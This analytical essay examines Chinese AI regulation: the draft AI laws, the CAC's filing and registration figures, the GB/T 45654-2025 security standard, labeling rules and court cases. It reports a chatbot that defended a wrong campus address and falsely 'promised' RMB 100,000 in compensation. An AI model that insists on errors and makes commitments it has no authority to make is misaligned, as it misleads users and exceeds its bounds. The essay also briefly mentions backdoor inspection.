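Fault tolerance takes two forms in the draft. Article 66 sets up supervised trials, in which regulators can ease entry conditions, risk assessments, audits and legal liability. Article 93 lets regulators reduce or waive administrative penalties for a firm that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the problem and accepts its punishment. Developers and providers that admit guilt can also have criminal penalties reduced or waived.

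Article 93 does not affect the patient's claim for compensation, which settles a question the 2023 abstract left open. Article 66 is vaguer because "legal liability" could include compensation. But regulators grant the relief it describes, which suggests that the term covers only the state's own penalties.

The sums at stake can be large. For an ordinary violation, Article 82 provides for a warning and the confiscation of illegal income, with a fine of up to RMB 1 million if the firm refuses to correct the problem. For a serious one, the limit is RMB 50 million "or five percent of the turnover of the previous year". If A had a turnover of RMB 2 billion, the percentage would come to:

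0.05 × RMB 2,000,000,000 = RMB 100,000,000

That is twice the fixed figure, and the translated text does not specify which limit applies. The two limits are equal at a turnover of RMB 1 billion, so for any firm above that size the maximum fine depends on how one reads "or". Under Article 83, regulators are to consider the firm's size, turnover, market share and record, which helps them choose an amount but does not set the maximum.

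### Permission before or registration after

The rival Model AI Law, from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui, would control dangerous AI earlier. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) gives the text of the first version. A national AI office would keep a "negative list", and nobody could develop or provide anything on it without a permit. An applicant would have to be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge and adequate staff, safety systems and funding. The office would normally decide within 45 days. Everything off the list would need only a filing. Zhou explains in the Beihang forum that version 2.0 drops the filing requirement for pure development and for services with few users.

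If foundation models like A's were on the list, A could not begin work without the permit. Under the scholars' draft, A could train and release the model first and register once regulators had classed it as critical. Wang and colleagues consider this the main difference between the drafts and the scholars' version friendlier to innovation. They overstate the contrast a little, because Article 49 of the scholars' draft would enforce any license requirement in another law or administrative regulation.

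Zhou objects to grading on the grounds that unclear standards disrupt firms' plans and raise their costs, but his own list is open to the same complaint. Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi, two of the commentators in Webster and Zhou, noted that version 1.0 gave no real criteria for what would go on the list. Both drafts leave the decisive boundary to regulators, but a mistake has different consequences in each. A list that is too long stops harmless projects before they start, while a critical class that is too narrow lets a dangerous model reach the public with only the developer's own risk assessment. For most software, the second mistake does less harm than the first because the firm can correct the product later. It is harder to accept for a medical model, or for open weights that nobody can recall.

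The model law handles open-source AI more carefully than the scholars' draft does, at least since its second version. Another commentator, Qiheng Chen, had criticized version 1.0 for treating open models like any others. Zhou reports that version 2.0 reduces or waives liability for providers of free, open-source AI under certain conditions, whereas the scholars' draft exempts them outright. Those conditions could include testing before release, which Han's argument gives no reason to abandon.

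The two projects are easy to confuse in later reporting. On 3 April 2025, MLex described an "updated academic proposal" with a stronger safe harbor, which was probably the model law rather than a revision of the scholars' draft. Legal Daily had reported the release of the model law's version 3.0 on 29 March, and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, says that this version keeps the negative list and introduces a safe harbor for generative AI. The MLex report is therefore no evidence that Zhang's group had revised Article 87 of its own draft. But the model law's team, which was the most attached to permits, had adopted a protection that Zhang proposed in 2023, although she had meant it for specialized models.

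## How Chinese regulators and courts have treated models and services since 2023

While scholars drafted statutes, the CAC had to decide which companies could offer generative AI to the public under the Interim Measures. It now has one procedure for services with their own models and another for apps that call a model it has already cleared.

### Filing a model, registering an app

Both procedures cover services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people, and providers start either one at their local cyberspace office. If company A, which trains the foundation model in the medical example, opens it to the public as a chatbot, A needs a national filing (备案) with the CAC. Company C, whose patient app calls A's model through an interface, needs only a registration (登记) with the local office if A has filed the model. The CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), also requires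 C to display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently in the app or on its product page.

The following figures combine the notice with the earlier totals in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures come from subtracting the 2025 additions.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally | Registrations per 100 filings |
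|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 35 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 58 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 77 |

In the first ten months of 2026, registrations (520) exceeded new filings (497) for the first time. In practice, the two procedures separate the model layer from the service layer, and local officials describe them that way. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) counts the city's more than 200 large models separately from its 147 registered products.

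But the division has two parts, filing and registration, where Zhang proposed three. Registration is for apps that directly call a filed model. If company B fine-tunes company A's filed model for medicine and offers the result to the public, B would seem to need its own filing, because the model is no longer the one A filed. That may be why filings still outnumber registrations, since the 1,245 filings are far too many to all be for foundation models trained from scratch.

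Zhang wanted the rules for foundation models to promote development, whereas the CAC reviews models more strictly than apps. However, it examines a model only as part of a public service.

The 2022 algorithm registry still operates alongside the new procedures, as Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026) of the law firm Han Kun note in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A company could therefore have to make one filing for its algorithm and another for its chatbot.

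### What the security standard requires

The tests for these services come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than binding, but its introduction links it to filing and registration, so firms seeking clearance have good reason to follow it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the final standard by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists Zhang among more than 80 main drafters. CSET had already translated a May 2024 draft and the standard's forerunner, TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024.

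Under the standard, a provider samples each source of training data before and after collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider must not use the source. The provider then filters everything it has collected. In the reference method for checking the result, assessors examine by hand at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must pass.

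In a separate test of the model itself, at least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to age discrimination and copyright infringement. The model must also refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. The reference method uses at least 500 test questions of each kind. Those it should answer include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse every sensitive subject.

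The standard defines "model-generated content" as a model's output before any further processing, so a keyword filter in C's app cannot help the model pass the 90 percent test. In this respect the standard treats the model itself as something to regulate, as Zhang wanted in 2023.

All of these requirements nevertheless fall on the "service provider", which must, for instance, regularly inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behavior). C cannot do that to a model it reaches only through an interface, so the standard alone would have reproduced the mismatch Zhang complained about. But A can also count as a provider, and the CAC's two procedures make the arrangement workable by putting A's model through the national filing.

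TC260-003 required providers that built services on another firm's model to use a foundation model already filed with the authorities. The model requirements of the 2025 standard do not include this rule. A provider must now give users summary information about the models and algorithms in its service, and it "should" disclose which foundation model it uses. The change has a limited effect because an app must still call a filed model to qualify for registration.

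A specialized model, such as B's medical model, does not have to answer questions outside its field, but its developer must then add those subjects to the test of what the model refuses. The standard also calls for stronger protection in sensitive uses, including medical information, counseling and finance. In those uses, the 31 risks include gross inaccuracy and answers too unreliable to help the user. For an ordinary chatbot, the provider only has to take technical measures to reduce errors. This grades systems by use, as Zhang proposed for the second layer, although the grading here also applies to C's app.

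CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The 5 percent rule is especially hard to enforce because much of the evidence is in the developer's own records.

### Labels that follow the content

China's 2025 labeling rules divide responsibility differently. In *Leading international practices in labeling AI-generated content* (2025), Zhang distinguishes explicit labels, which visibly show that AI generated the content, from implicit labels in a file's metadata, which record who generated and distributed it.

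If C's app draws a picture of how to inject a drug, C must add both kinds of label. If a patient posts the picture on a video site, the patient must declare that AI made it, and the site must check the metadata and add a visible notice. The app store must check C's labeling materials when it reviews the app.

Zhang's analysis assigns duties at each stage of the content's production, dissemination and use. These stages all come after the model's work is done, so they divide what the 2023 article treated as a single service layer. They also cover video sites and app stores, which that article's three layers leave out. Under this analysis, A has no separate duty as the model's developer.

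Zhang expects labeling to move eventually from a formal check of whether a machine made something to an evaluation of whether it is reliable enough, which would be a much larger task. A label can prove that the picture came from C's app, but the patient can't learn from it whether the injection is safe, however good watermarks become. Accuracy testing, which the security standard uses for medical services, is a better way to judge reliability.

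Enforcement has so far concentrated on products and content. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in the February 2026 issue of its *人工智能月刊* that the CAC cracked down on false information without AI labels. By July, according to a later issue, the first phase of a wider campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the combined total of filings and registrations three months later. The categories may not match, but the gap suggests that many products never went through either procedure.

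### The promise of RMB 100,000

In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot app about university admissions and received the wrong address for a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot defended its answer, "promised" to pay RMB 100,000 if the answer was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there. Ivy Liang (2026) of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the court dismissed the claims in January 2026 and that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

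An AI is not a legal subject under Chinese law and cannot act as a company's agent, so the court held that the promise did not express the company's intention and did not bind it.

The court classified the chatbot that gave the false address as a service rather than a product under the Product Quality Law. If it were a product, the company could be liable for a defect even if it had not been careless. The court reasoned that a general chatbot has no single defined use and no workable quality standard, and that its provider cannot foresee or control every answer. It also thought that liability without fault would overburden the industry.

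The user therefore had to show that the company was at fault, not just that the answer was wrong. Liang summarizes the test as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic on accuracy. A provider must keep out illegal content, warn users clearly that the system makes mistakes, and take reasonable technical steps to reduce them, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering.

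This reasoning applies to Zhang's service layer, and its tolerance of honest mistakes resembles her fault tolerance. But fault tolerance, as the scholars' draft later developed it, excuses a firm from state penalties, while the Hangzhou court was deciding whether a user should get compensation. Because the defendant had both developed and operated the system, the court also didn't have to determine whether a mistake came from the foundation model, a later adaptation or the app, which Zhang's three layers are meant to help establish.

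The judgment is also an unreliable guide to a medical case. The court's point about the lack of a quality standard is persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot, but C's app has a narrower purpose, and the national standard already treats gross medical inaccuracy as a safety risk. A patient who took the wrong dose could argue that reasonable care required much more than a warning at the bottom of the screen. Liang expects courts to demand more of providers that have more control and profit more from the service.

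Another case is more relevant to the specialized-model layer. Users of an AI platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, to train models that produced lookalikes. The court treated the platform as an online service provider and held it liable for contributing to copyright infringement. Courts in such cases look at whether the platform profited and whether it had reasonable controls, such as filters and a complaints channel. A safe harbor for specialized models would need conditions like these, though the court reached them through existing copyright law.

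### A general law still in preparation

China has no general AI law as of December 2026. The most recent official statement came on 3 November from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department director at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. Wang promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, Qin Jianxing (2026) reported in the Caixin article *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. Separate laws would deal with shared inputs such as data, computing power and algorithms, and with important uses of AI.

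The formal timetable for a comprehensive AI law is less definite. Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview in Legal Daily, describes the legislative plans published in May. In them, the State Council called for faster progress on the law, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would have to consider the bill, listed AI only as a preparatory project, to be taken up when circumstances allow. The ten items that People's Daily (2026) listed for the committee's August session did not include an AI bill.

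Wang's description of the coming rules overlaps with Zhang's tools of agile governance and fault tolerance. According to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the government plans transition periods for companies, supervised trials in particular industries and regular reviews to remove outdated rules. Developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. But Wang separates inputs from uses, rather than following Zhang's division into foundation models, specialized models and services.

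### Zhang's account in 2026

Zhang now puts less emphasis on structure. In her April 2026 article, she called China's approach "small, fast and targeted" and described it as driven by concrete problems, focused on applications and built up one rule at a time. Her latest example is the rules for AI companions and other human-like services, which came into force in July. Regulators saw that users might become emotionally dependent on such systems and wrote rules for that problem without first having to settle the legal position of the underlying models.

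The 2023 proposal took the opposite approach, setting rules for each stage of production before particular harms appeared. The two approaches are compatible if the small rules come first and a general law later structures them. Zhang expects a "more comprehensive, higher-level" framework. She was also describing China's record to foreign readers, so the article is weak evidence that she has abandoned the earlier plan.

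However, Zhou Hui's argument that every app inherits its model's defects counts against the newer approach, because regulators who respond to visible problems may examine the model last. Zhang comes close to the same argument when she describes generative systems as "foundational tools rather than discrete services" whose risks can appear unpredictably in many settings. Both points are reasons to have some rules for the model before anything goes wrong.

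### Influence and resemblance

Several features of current practice resemble Zhang's proposal, but the resemblance is not evidence that she caused them. Separate procedures for models and apps have an obvious practical benefit, since examining the same model again for every app that calls it would waste officials' time. The supervised trials follow the government's own five-year plan, which calls for them in a passage quoted by Phoenix. The Hangzhou court could reach its result through ordinary tort law.

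Her description of the regulatory style is not distinctive either. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences used the same expression, 小快灵, in the Legal Daily interview, and Yao argued in May for legislation that moves "fast in small steps".

The evidence of Zhang's personal influence is narrower. In the introduction to its translation of her labeling analysis, the newsletter Geopolitechs says she contributed actively to official consultations on AI, though its author also calls her a close friend. The security standard's list of drafters is firmer evidence. Zhang is listed fourteenth, and her university is among the drafting organizations, alongside Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. She therefore took part in writing a text that regulators use, but the list does not connect her with any particular clause, and the standard grew out of the committee's own February 2024 document.
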